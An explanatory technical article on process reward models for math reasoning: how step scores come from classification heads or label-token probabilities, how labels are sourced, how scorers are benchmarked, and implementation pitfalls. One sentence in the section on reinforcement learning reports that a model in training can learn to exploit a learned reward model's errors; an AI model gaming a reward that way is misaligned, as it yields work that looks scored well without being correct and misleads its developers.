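# Classification Heads and Label-Token Prediction for Scoring Reasoning Steps

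## What is a step score, and what does the model compute it from?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that reads a worked solution and scores each step for correctness. An outcome reward model, by contrast, gives the whole solution a single score. Most of the research is on mathematics, where a solution is a chain of short written steps and an error in one step can invalidate every step after it. To score step *i*, the PRM takes the problem and all steps up to and including *i* as input, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

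A small example will serve here and in later sections. Pens cost 3 dollars each; what do four pens and a 2-dollar pad cost together? A model answers in two steps:

- Step 1: "4 × 3 = 12"
- Step 2: "12 + 2 = 15"

Step 1 is right, but Step 2 is wrong because the total is 14 dollars. A good PRM gives Step 1 a high score and Step 2 a low one.

### What step scores are for

The simplest use of step scores is choosing among sampled solutions. A language model writes many solutions to the same problem, the PRM scores them, and the best-scoring one becomes the answer. Each solution needs a single score, so its step scores have to be combined. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest. If a PRM gives the two pen steps 0.9 and 0.1, the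 product is 0.09 and the minimum is 0.1, and another solution that ends in 14 should score higher under either rule. Choosing from 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM that Lightman and colleagues built from GPT-4 picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems.

Step scores can also guide a search while the language model is still writing the solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common pattern as a tree in which the language model proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the search extends only the promising branches. In the pens example, the search could drop "12 + 2 = 15", keep the correct first step, and sample another second step.

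The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes solutions and receives a reward for good ones, and a PRM can give that reward at each step instead of once at the end. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% after the same training with an outcome reward model. A check of the final answer is hard to exploit, but a PRM is a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that its scores can be biased or miscalibrated and that the model in training can learn to exploit its mistakes.

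### Where step labels come from

Training a PRM requires solutions with a label on each step. Lightman and colleagues had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea, or one that is subtly misleading. Their data set, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Supervision stops at the first wrong step, partly to keep down the cost of labelling. Later steps are also hard to judge on their own. If the pens solution went on to say that a 20-dollar note leaves 5 dollars in change, the subtraction would be valid but the conclusion would be false, because the total it relies on is wrong.

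Human marking is expensive, so Wang and colleagues labelled steps by sampling instead. A second model, the "completer", starts from each step and writes eight continuations, each ending in a final answer. The step then gets either a soft label, which is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer, or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

These labels can be wrong. In the pens problem, all eight continuations from step 1 will probably reach 14, so its soft and hard labels are both 1. Suppose that after step 2, seven continuations keep the incorrect 15 and the eighth corrects it. The soft label is 1/8, but the hard label is 1, so a false step enters the training data as a good one. A correct step can also be labeled as bad if the completer cannot finish the problem.

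Sampling therefore measures the chance of success from a given point, which is related to the correctness of the step but different from it. Liu and colleagues call the two kinds of label "value" and "correctness". A third source of labels is a strong language model that judges each step in place of a human, as in the experiments in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

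### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for the rest of the computation, which runs as follows in a GPT-type model.

The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. After a final rescaling, the model has one vector for each position $t$, called the hidden state $h_t$. The part of the network that produces the hidden states is called the backbone.

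What remains is a single matrix. The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the hidden state. Multiplying the two,

$$z_t = W h_t,$$

gives one number per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits. A logit is a raw score and can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

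$$p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(z_t(v))}{\sum_u \exp(z_t(u))},$$

where $v$ is the token of interest and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would change nothing, because the common factor cancels. Only the differences between logits matter. When a language model writes text, it picks its next token from this distribution.

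A step score comes from the same computation at one chosen position, either the last token of the step or a marker token that the designer adds after it. A classification head is a small new layer that maps the hidden state at that position to one score or to a few class scores. Label-token prediction instead keeps the unembedding matrix and uses the probability of a designated vocabulary token, such as "+", as the score. The literature switches freely between the two methods. For example, Lambert's textbook chapter *Reward Modeling* describes PRMs as traditionally outputting a token at the end of each step, but its sample code uses a new three-class head.

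Either way, the backbone has to do the checking, because the readout can only use information that is already in the vector. For step 2 to get a low score, the layers must have detected by the end of the line that 12 + 2 is not 15.

### Why a step score cannot look ahead

Nearly all of these models are causal, meaning they read from left to right and predict each token from the ones before it. In each layer, attention gives every pair of positions a score and converts the scores to weights with a softmax. Before the softmax, a mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero. Because every layer applies this mask, information from a later token cannot reach an earlier position, even indirectly. Phuong and Hutter state that the attention output up to position $t$ depends only on the input up to position $t$.

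The hidden state at the end of "4 × 3 = 12" is the same vector whether the next line reads "12 + 2 = 15" or "12 + 2 = 14". A causal PRM with an immediate readout therefore cannot use later steps to score earlier ones, as a human marker can when an absurd answer sends them back to find the step that caused it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design meant to address this, BiPRM, which adds a second evaluation running from right to left so that later steps can inform the scores of earlier ones.

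The mask also saves a lot of computation. A single forward pass over a text yields the logits for all its positions (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026), so a PRM can score a twenty-step solution in one pass, as Lightman and colleagues did at test time.

A single vector can identify the whole text of a long solution so far. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about architecture and training, two different inputs almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, in which no two inputs had the same state. But a small readout may still be unable to tell from the vector whether a step is right, because the differences between states may not track correctness in a form the readout can detect.

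### How researchers test a step scorer

Best-of-N evaluates a scorer on the first use of step scores. A language model samples N solutions to each problem, the scorer picks one, and a checker compares its final answer with the reference. The result is the share of problems for which the picked solution has the correct final answer. The test is easy to run because it needs no step labels, but it checks only final answers, so picking a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning does not lower the result.

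*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests the steps directly, using 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, the competition set MATH, and two Olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or recorded that there was none. The team kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, which a final-answer check would pass, 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH contained a wrong step.

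The scorer has the same task as the experts. For the pens solution the right response is "step 2"; "step 1" and "no error" both count as failures. The benchmark records two accuracies, $a$ on flawed solutions and $b$ on correct ones, and combines them in their harmonic mean, which it calls F1:

$$F1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. One PRM in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues had accuracies of 53.1% and 95.3% on the GSM8K part, for an F1 of 68.2. Another had accuracies of 4.0% and 95.0% on Omni-MATH, for an F1 of 7.7. A plain average would give it 49.5, but the lower score is fair because the model almost never finds the error.

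A PRM produces scores, but ProcessBench requires the number of a step, so the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. The first step that scores below it is the predicted error. For two PRMs with scalar scores, Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and used it for the other three parts. The choice of cut-off can determine whether a prediction is correct. Suppose a PRM gives the pen steps scores of 0.45 and 0.1. Step 2 is the wrong one, so the ranking is correct, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the predicted error is step 1.

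The two tests can disagree about which scorer is better. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources and ran both tests, with eight samples per problem for best-of-N:

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

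The order reverses from one column to the other. The best-of-8 differences are also small, and majority voting among the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all three PRMs. On ProcessBench, the source of the labels alone changes the score by 16 points, and the best result came from fewer than a third as many samples. A comparison between a head and a label token is therefore hard to interpret if the labels also change.

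### Two meanings of "generative"

Much of the literature sorts PRMs into "discriminative" and "generative", but these categories often don't correspond to "classification head" and "label token", because authors use "generative" for two different things.

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, call a PRM generative if it learns by next-token prediction to output a special token for the correctness of a step. Their example is the PRM of Lightman and colleagues, which outputs only that token. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) also counts scorers that use the likelihood of words such as "correct" or "yes" as generative. Liu and colleagues instead call a PRM generative if it reasons in natural language before giving a reward, and discriminative if it gives the reward directly. Their overview of representative models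 therefore lists PRM800K, which comes from the same work by Lightman and colleagues, as discriminative.

A verifier can write a critique first whether it takes its score from a label token or from a head. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, GenRM writes out its reasoning and then takes the probability of a token such as "Yes", while CLoud writes a critique and then applies a reward head. The survey also reports that generative reward models typically beat discriminative ones with the same base model in some reasoning tasks. However, this compares verifiers that write a critique with verifiers that do not. Writing the critique gives the model extra computation before its verdict, so the result does not show whether a label token is better than a head.

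## How does a classification head score a step?

A classification head takes the place of the unembedding matrix, so the model gives a score at the end of each step instead of one logit for every token in the vocabulary. For the pens solution, the procedure is:

1. Insert a marker token after each step. The input is then the problem, "4 × 3 = 12", a marker, "12 + 2 = 15", and another marker.
2. Run the backbone once over the whole text.
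3. Take the hidden state at each marker.
4. Apply the head to each of these hidden states, which gives one logit, or one logit per class.
5. Convert the result to a score between 0 and 1, using a sigmoid for one logit or a softmax for two.

The marker is the same token every time, so its hidden state differs from step to step only because of the text before it. The last token of each step would also work, but steps end in different tokens, such as a digit, a full stop or a bracket. A marker gives the head one kind of position to learn from, which software can easily find.

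### From hidden state to score

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state at the marker after step $i$. The simplest head is linear. It consists of a vector $w$, as long as the hidden state, and a single number $b$, called the bias:

$$z_i = w \cdot h_i + b, \qquad s_i = \sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}.$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid $\sigma$ then maps the logit $z_i$ to the score $s_i$. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, large positive logits give scores near 1, and large negative logits give scores near 0.

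Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the hidden state is (1.0, 0.2) after Step 1 of the pens solution and (−0.8, 1.0) after Step 2, and that training has produced $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.4$. The logits are 2.2 and −2.2, so the correct step scores 0.90 and the wrong one 0.10.

A head can also have two outputs, one logit for "good" and one for "bad". The score is then the softmax probability of "good", which depends only on the difference between the logits:

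$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i^{\text{good}}}}{e^{z_i^{\text{good}}}+e^{z_i^{\text{bad}}}} = \sigma\left(z_i^{\text{good}} - z_i^{\text{bad}}\right).$$

A linear head with two outputs can therefore produce exactly the same scores as a linear head with one.

A two-layer head is more flexible:

$$z_i = U\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A h_i + a) + c.$$

Here $A$ and $U$ are matrices, $a$ and $c$ are biases, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. Without ReLU, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. In the pens example, suppose $A$ leaves the hidden state unchanged and the biases are zero. ReLU keeps (1.0, 0.2) as it is and turns (−0.8, 1.0) into (0, 1.0). If the "good" logit is the first entry minus the second, and the "bad" logit is the second minus the first, the scores are 0.83 and 0.12.

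The extra layer helps when no single flat boundary separates good steps from bad ones. For example, if a step were wrong when exactly one of two hidden-state entries was positive and correct otherwise, a two-layer head could separate the cases but a linear head could not. In practice, training usually adjusts the backbone too, and the backbone can learn to produce hidden states that a linear head can separate.

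### Training at the markers only

Each marker comes with a label $y_i$, 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes per-step cross-entropy as the common loss for PRMs with binary labels. Averaged over the $n$ markers in a solution, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log s_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_i)\Big].$$

With scores of 0.90 and 0.10, each pen step adds about 0.11 to the loss. If the wrong step had scored 0.90, it would have added 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the loss.

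Training software leaves all other tokens out of the sum by labeling them with a special value, usually −100, that tells the loss to skip them. Hugging Face's *test prm trainer*, a test file for the widely used training library TRL, contains a 15-token example with two steps. The tenth token has the label 1, the fifteenth has the label 0, and the other thirteen have −100. Each step ends with a double line break instead of a special marker. The line break takes up two tokens, and the label is on the second. The model in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* has a two-class head on a small Qwen model, and its training labels come from Math-Shepherd.

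Masking removes a token from the loss but not from the input. The digits in "12 + 2 = 15" have no labels, but they still help determine the hidden state at the next marker.

The head can still produce a number at every token, but numbers away from the markers have no defined meaning because the head was trained on labels only at the markers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a reward model that scores whole summaries and takes its reward from the end-of-text token. For one summary, the reward at that token was 0.65, while the head's outputs at earlier tokens were almost all negative, some below −6. Software that reads the wrong token can therefore get a very different score.

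### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is an openly released scorer from Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, and comes in versions with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen's mathematical chat models and replaced the output layer with what they call a "scalar-value head", made of two linear layers. They trained the released versions with cross-entropy loss at the end of each step.

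The released model has two outputs, despite the name "scalar-value head". According to Qwen's model card, users insert one special token after every step, apply a softmax to the two logits there, and take the probability of the positive class. In the code of vLLM, a library for running language models, the head consists of a linear layer that keeps the width of the hidden state, a ReLU, and a linear layer with two outputs. WorldPM-72B, a Qwen model that scores whole responses, has the same structure but only one output, according to Hugging Face's *WorldPM-72B / modeling_qwen2_rm.py*.

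The head is small compared with the layer it replaces. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model derived from the 7-billion version lists a hidden state of 3,584 entries and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The parameter counts follow from these two numbers:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Head, layer 1 | 3,584 × 3,584 weights and 3,584 biases | 12,848,640 |
| Head, layer 2 | 2 × 3,584 weights and 2 biases | 7,170 |
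| Whole head | | 12,855,810 |
| Removed unembedding matrix | 152,064 × 3,584 weights | 544,997,376 |

The head has 2.4% as many parameters as the unembedding matrix, and nearly all of them are in layer 1. A linear head with one output would need only 3,585 parameters. Removing the unembedding matrix reduces the model's parameter count because the model has a separate matrix for looking up input tokens. Some models use one matrix for both purposes and would have to keep it.

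The weight files that Qwen published do not seem to benefit from this saving. They add up to 15.25 gigabytes, or about 7.63 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter, but the backbone and head should have about 7.08 billion according to the configuration. The difference is almost exactly the size of the unembedding matrix, so the files evidently still contain it. vLLM's loading code skips any weights stored under the output layer's name.

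The model card includes a worked example in which neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, later paint a third of them white, and then add another 18 pink ones. The question is how many more pink flamingos than white there are at the end. The answer is 24, but the solution on the card gets 30 because its second step counts 18 pink flamingos after the painting instead of 12. The model scores the four steps 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00.

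The scorer gives the incorrect step a low score, but it then gives nearly the maximum score to two steps that build on the error, including the one that states the wrong answer. This fits the way Zhang and colleagues prepared their data. They deleted every step after the first incorrect one, so the model was never trained on what to output there. A high score after a low one is therefore not evidence that the solution has corrected its error. Taking the product or the minimum of the step scores still gives the whole solution a low score, about 0.19 in both cases.

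The head also depends on the input having the same format as in training. ZaandaTeika's *Qwen2.5-7B-SHARP-Step*, which detects hallucinated steps, uses Qwen's head design and marker but takes plain text with a double line break after each marker. Qwen's example uses the chat format and joins the steps with markers alone.

### ToolComp and the placement of markers

In a mathematical solution, the end of a step is the obvious place for a marker. The designer has more choice with an AI agent that uses tools, because each step has several parts. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer questions with tools such as web search, a calculator and Python. Each agent step consists of a thought, an action (the choice of tool), an action input (what to send to the tool) and an observation (what the tool returns).

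One process reward model (PRM) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a single linear layer that outputs one number per token. Its loss is the binary cross-entropy averaged over special marker tokens. For the training data, GPT-4o corrected a weaker agent's steps. This gave 14,932 pairs, with the original step labeled wrong and the correction labeled right.

Nath and colleagues trained four versions with markers in different places. Each version ranked 30 attempts at every problem, and the test was whether the top-ranked attempt had the correct final answer:

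| Marker placement | Markers per step | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After the observation | 1 | 60.25 |
| After the action input | 1 | 55.43 |
| After every part, including the observation | 4 | 49.48 |
| After every part except the observation | 3 | 45.70 |

Including the observation adds about four or five points. The causal mask may explain this gain. If a search returns an error message, for example, only a marker placed after the message can reflect it.

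Scoring each part separately lowers accuracy by about ten points. Nath and colleagues suggest that labels on small parts are noisier and constrain the model too much. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this effect, because extra markers also change how many scores are combined for each attempt.

How the scores are combined matters even more than where the markers go. The best version reached 60.25% when each attempt was scored by its highest step score, but only 25.74% with the average, 23.68% with the minimum and 23.06% with the product. An agent can make a bad tool call, notice the error and still finish correctly, but the minimum and the average still penalise it for the bad call. The highest score also tends to come from a late step, which is a better indicator of whether the attempt succeeded. The product and the minimum make more sense in mathematics, where one uncorrected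 error makes the solution wrong.

### Before any training

The backbone starts from pretrained weights, but the head is new and usually starts from small random weights. Huang and colleagues draw the weights of their linear head from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For $d = 3{,}584$, the standard deviation is about 0.017. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-layer head to score whole responses. That head also starts from small random weights, with its biases set to zero.

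The square root keeps the first logits at a sensible size, with a standard deviation of about 1. After the backbone's final rescaling, a typical entry of the hidden state has a size of roughly 1. The dot product adds up $d$ random terms, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{d}$ times that of a single weight. About two-thirds of untrained scores therefore fall between 0.27 and 0.73. These scores vary from step to step but are unrelated to correctness. Huang and colleagues also found that the earlier paper whose method they follow misprints the value as $1/(d+1)$. At this width, that value is sixty times smaller, and most untrained scores would fall between 0.496 and 0.504.

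Setting every weight in the head to zero gives every step a score of exactly 0.5 and a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A linear head can still learn from this start, because the gradient for its weights is the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, $s_i - y_i$, multiplied by the hidden state, which is not zero. A two-layer head with ReLU can't learn to tell steps apart if both layers start at zero. Layer 1 outputs zero, so layer 2's weights receive no update, and because those weights are zero, no gradient reaches layer 1. Only the final bias can change, so every step keeps getting the same score. At least one layer therefore needs random starting weights, but then the head's early errors also pass back into the pretrained backbone.

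The pens example shows how quickly a linear head can move away from zero. If the two hidden states stay fixed and the head starts with $w = (0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, one gradient step on the average loss with a learning rate of 2 changes the weights to (0.9, −0.4). The bias stays at 0 because the two labels' contributions to its gradient cancel. Step 1 then scores 0.69 and Step 2 scores 0.25.

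## How does predicting a label token score a step?

In label-token prediction, the designer picks two or three vocabulary tokens to stand for verdicts and trains the model to predict the right one at the end of each step. This adds no new layer to the model. If the label tokens are "+" and "-", a well-trained scorer makes "+" likely after "4 × 3 = 12" and "-" likely after "12 + 2 = 15".

At the end of the step, the software only has to look up the probabilities of one or two label tokens, so the model doesn't have to write the label out.

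### The PRM800K scorer

The PRM of Lightman and colleagues has three labels, for positive, negative and neutral steps. It predicts a single token after the last token of each step, and training maximises the likelihood of the correct one. Averaged over $n$ labelled steps, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(\ell_i),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the label token for step $i$ and $p_i$ is the model's next-token distribution at the end of that step. Language models learn to predict ordinary text with the same loss. A training example is a solution up to some labelled step, and the label is simply the token that comes next, so an ordinary language-model pipeline can do the training without changes. At test time, one forward pass scores every step.

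Fine-tuning a pretrained model to predict label tokens uses the same software but changes the task considerably. At the end of a line, the pretrained model predicts how the next line begins, and fine-tuning has to make it predict a label judging the step instead. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a large distribution shift, and they needed low learning rates to keep training stable. They started from the GPT-4 base model, which they had first trained further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text.

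Three labels leave open what to do with "neutral". Suppose the PRM gives a step probabilities of 0.6 for positive, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. The step scores 0.9 if neutral counts as good and 0.6 if it counts as bad. The step scores then have to be combined, by taking either their product or their minimum. Lightman and colleagues tried all four combinations on their 500 test problems:

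| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

"Let's Verify Step by Step" scores a solution by multiplying its step scores, and counts neutral steps as good. However, the best scoring rule solved only four more problems out of 500 than the worst. Multiplying also has a slight bias against long solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a five-step solution gets 0.90 and a twenty-step solution gets 0.67, whereas taking the minimum step score gives both 0.98.

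### Math-Shepherd and the two-token score

Math-Shepherd reduced the labels to two tokens, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential", and used hard labels so that a standard language-model pipeline could train on them. Wang and colleagues found little difference between using two classes and three.

The Math-Shepherd model card shows how to run the released 7-billion-parameter scorer. The two label tokens are the ordinary signs "+" and "-". The marker token is "ки", a pair of Cyrillic letters that hardly ever occurs in English mathematics, and the user inserts it after each step. The code runs the model once, keeps only the logits for "+" and "-", and applies a softmax to that pair:

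$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i(+)}}{e^{z_i(+)}+e^{z_i(-)}} = \frac{p_i(+)}{p_i(+)+p_i(-)}.$$

This is the two-token score. The code computes it at every position in the text and then discards all the values except those at the markers. For the pens solution, the numbers might look like this:

| | Probability of "+" | Probability of "-" | All other tokens | Two-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker after Step 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
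| Marker after Step 2 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model card's example is a word problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. It has two four-step solutions that are identical until the last step, where one gives the correct answer of 18 dollars and the other gives 17. The scores for the correct solution are 0.9955, 0.9958, 0.9983 and 0.9957. The other solution has the same first three scores, because the model is causal, and a score of 0.0240 for the last step.

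Some scorers use the plain probability of the good token without renormalising. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) does this for a PRM that checks reasoning about faulty computer programs, and that PRM was right 77.1% of the time on a set of steps with human-verified labels. The plain and renormalised scores are usually close after training, because the loss lowers the probability of every token except the correct label, but they can be far apart before training. For example, a model that gives "+" a probability of 0.002 and "-" a probability of 0.001 has a renormalised score of 0.67. That looks like mild approval of the step, but it is very little evidence of the step's quality because the other 99.7% of the probability is on other tokens.

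*DreamPRM-1.5* (2025), which scores reasoning about images, first fine-tunes the model to follow the prompt and reliably produce "+" or "-". A later stage optimises the scores.

The same method works with more than two labels if each has a weight. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests a version with three signs: "+" if a step raises the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, "=" if it leaves the share unchanged, and "-" if it lowers it. The weights are 1, 0 and −1, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a score of −0.6. In the pens example, the share falls from eight in eight to one in eight, so Step 2 is labelled "-". The two-sign version labels a step "+" if any continuation succeeds, so Step 2 would get a "+".

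### Labels as targets, or labels in the text

A label can be purely a training target, or it can also be part of the text that the model reads. With the pens solution, the two layouts look like this:

| | Labels as targets only | Labels in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Input before the verdict on Step 1 | problem, "4 × 3 = 12", marker | problem, "4 × 3 = 12" |
| Input before the verdict on Step 2 | problem, "4 × 3 = 12", marker, "12 + 2 = 15", marker | problem, "4 × 3 = 12", "+", "12 + 2 = 15" |
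| What the model learns to predict | "+" at the first marker, "-" at the second | "+" after Step 1, "-" after Step 2 |

When labels are used only as training targets, the marker after each step is the same token whether the step is right or wrong. The input therefore has the same form in training and at test time, and the user doesn't have to supply any labels. Math-Shepherd works this way. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also puts an identical marker after every step and computes each score from the problem and the steps so far.

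The main mistake to avoid in this layout is an off-by-one error. Training software for language models normally compares the prediction at each position with the token at the *next* position. If a programmer stores "+" as the target at the marker's own position, this built-in shift trains the model to predict "+" one token too early. The score is then read at the marker, where the model was never trained to predict a label.

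When labels are part of the text, the text is usually formatted as a chat. In *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the problem and the first step in a user message, and the model's whole reply is "+" or "-". The next user message contains the second step, and so on. The loss covers only the replies. They chose this format so that an existing training package for chat models could handle the data directly. VisualPRM and DreamPRM-1.5 use the same format. It needs no separate marker because every reply starts after the same fixed tokens.

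At test time, nobody knows the correct labels, but the earlier replies can't be empty. Xiong and colleagues put "+" in every reply and read the probability of "+" at each position in a single pass. Each "+" affects the scores of all later steps but not the score of its own step, because the model makes that prediction before it reads the sign.

With this filling, the score of a step is the probability that it is right *given that every earlier step is right*. That is the quantity a search for the first error needs, and Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, build on it. They take a language model that has had no training on step labels, write "+" after each step before a suspected error and "-" after the suspected step, and add up the logarithms of the two-token probabilities of those signs:

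$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}.$$

If there is no error, every step gets a "+" and the first term drops out. Suppose the probability of "+" is 0.9 after Step 1 and, with that "+" in place, 0.1 after Step 2. Before taking logarithms, the three possibilities come to:

- error in Step 1: 0.1
- error in Step 2: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- no error: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The highest value correctly points to Step 2.

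The filled-in "+" signs cause a problem after the first error. If the pens solution continues with "20 − 15 = 5" for the change from a 20-dollar note, the model's input for that step includes "12 + 2 = 15" followed by a "+", which marks a false total as correct. How much this matters depends on the training data. If the labels stop at the first wrong step, as in PRM800K, every earlier sign in the training text is a "+". The filled-in text then matches the training text up to and including the first error, and only the scores after it are unreliable.

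VisualPRM instead has labels on all steps, so its training text can contain a "-" followed by further steps. When the labels come from sampled continuations, one "-" also tends to follow another, because a solution that can't be recovered at one step usually can't be recovered at the next. A model can therefore learn to copy the previous sign. If it does, a row of filled-in plus signs at test time would raise the scores of the steps after an error. Xiong and colleagues average the step scores, so any inflated scores would raise the solution's overall score.

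Gadetsky and colleagues ran into a related problem when they put several labelled solutions into one input. The combored score could become very high whenever all the solutions had the same position marked as the first error, wherever the real errors were, because the model continued the pattern in the earlier solutions. They added a correction for this, and they use the labelled text only to train a separate PRM. This PRM has a marker after each step and a two-layer head, and it scores each solution on its own.

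Filling in plus signs still produces a usable scorer. When Xiong and colleagues used their PRM to choose among 1,024 solutions by a Mistral model, accuracy on MATH was 46.3%, compared with 36.8% for majority voting. With a stronger DeepSeek model, the gain was small, 58.1% against 57.4%. These results don't show how much the false plus signs reduce accuracy, because the experiment didn't include a version without them.

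The alternative is to fill in the scorer's own verdicts. The text then records its real outputs, but the scorer must score each step before starting the next, and a wrong verdict remains in the input for the rest of the solution. The designer also has to choose a cut-off for turning each score into a sign.

*VRPRM* (2025), another scorer for problems with images, trains its model to judge steps one message at a time. The model first writes an overall analysis. Each later message gives it the current step and the previous judgments, and it replies with only "0" or "1". Some steps in the training data have no reliable label. Leaving them out would create gaps in the history, so VRPRM keeps a verdict from another language model, Kimi, in the text and excludes that reply from the loss.

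### Ordinary words, rare tokens and new tokens

Most label tokens are ordinary words or signs, such as "yes" or "+", and a pretrained model already has vectors for them that reflect how people use them. A prompt alone can therefore produce a score. Gadetsky and colleagues score steps this way with "+" and "-". Ye and colleagues use a prompt such as "Does this step contain an error?" and renormalise the probabilities over "yes" and "no". With this wording, "no" indicates a correct step, so code written for a prompt that asks whether the step is correct would invert every score.

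An ordinary token can be a misleading label because it has other uses. After "4 × 3 = 12", a language model may give "+" a high probability because the calculation might continue with "+ 2", not because the step is right. A marker or a new chat message separates the label from the arithmetic, and fine-tuning can teach the model to use the token as a label. Without either, the score may partly measure how likely the formula is to continue with a plus sign.

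A rare token from the existing vocabulary avoids this conflict. Math-Shepherd uses "ки" as a marker, and a designer could choose label tokens in the same way. The vocabulary and the unembedding matrix keep their size, so existing software can still load the model. But the token's vector reflects its old use, which has nothing to do with correct steps, and its probability after a line of mathematics starts out close to zero. Fine-tuning has to teach the model the token's new meaning. A solution written in Russian could also contain "ки" inside an ordinary word, and the software might then report a score in the middle of a step.

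The third option is to add new tokens to the vocabulary. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the output layer of their model, PathFinder-PRM, and added the tokens `<+>` and `<->`. A new token cannot clash with anything in the solution, and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) always treats it as one unit. Each new token needs a new row in the unembedding matrix, and that row, like the weights of a new head, has not been pretrained. The token also needs a new input vector, but this matters only if the label appears in the model's input and is not just a prediction target.

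A model with new tokens also needs the tokenizer that includes them. If a user loads the original tokenizer by mistake, it splits the bracketed sign into ordinary characters, and the scorer receives input unlike its training data.

### Reading the wrong token

To a reader, "+" looks the same with or without a space before it. In many vocabularies the two are separate tokens, each with its own logit. Suppose the probabilities at the end of a step are:

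| | "+" | "-" | Two-token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leading space | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Without a leading space | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

If the model was trained on the versions with a space, 0.88 is the intended score. Code that looks up the other pair returns 0.25 and reports a good step as bad. It raises no error, because both pairs are valid tokens and both scores lie between 0 and 1.

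The Math-Shepherd code gets its token numbers, 648 and 387, by encoding the string "+ -" and dropping the start-of-text token. Mistral's tokenizer adds a space in front of any text it encodes, and the string already has a space before the minus sign, so both numbers belong to the versions with a leading space. In a chat, a reply often comes directly after a line break, where the version without a space is more likely, so the right token number depends on the layout as well as on the model.

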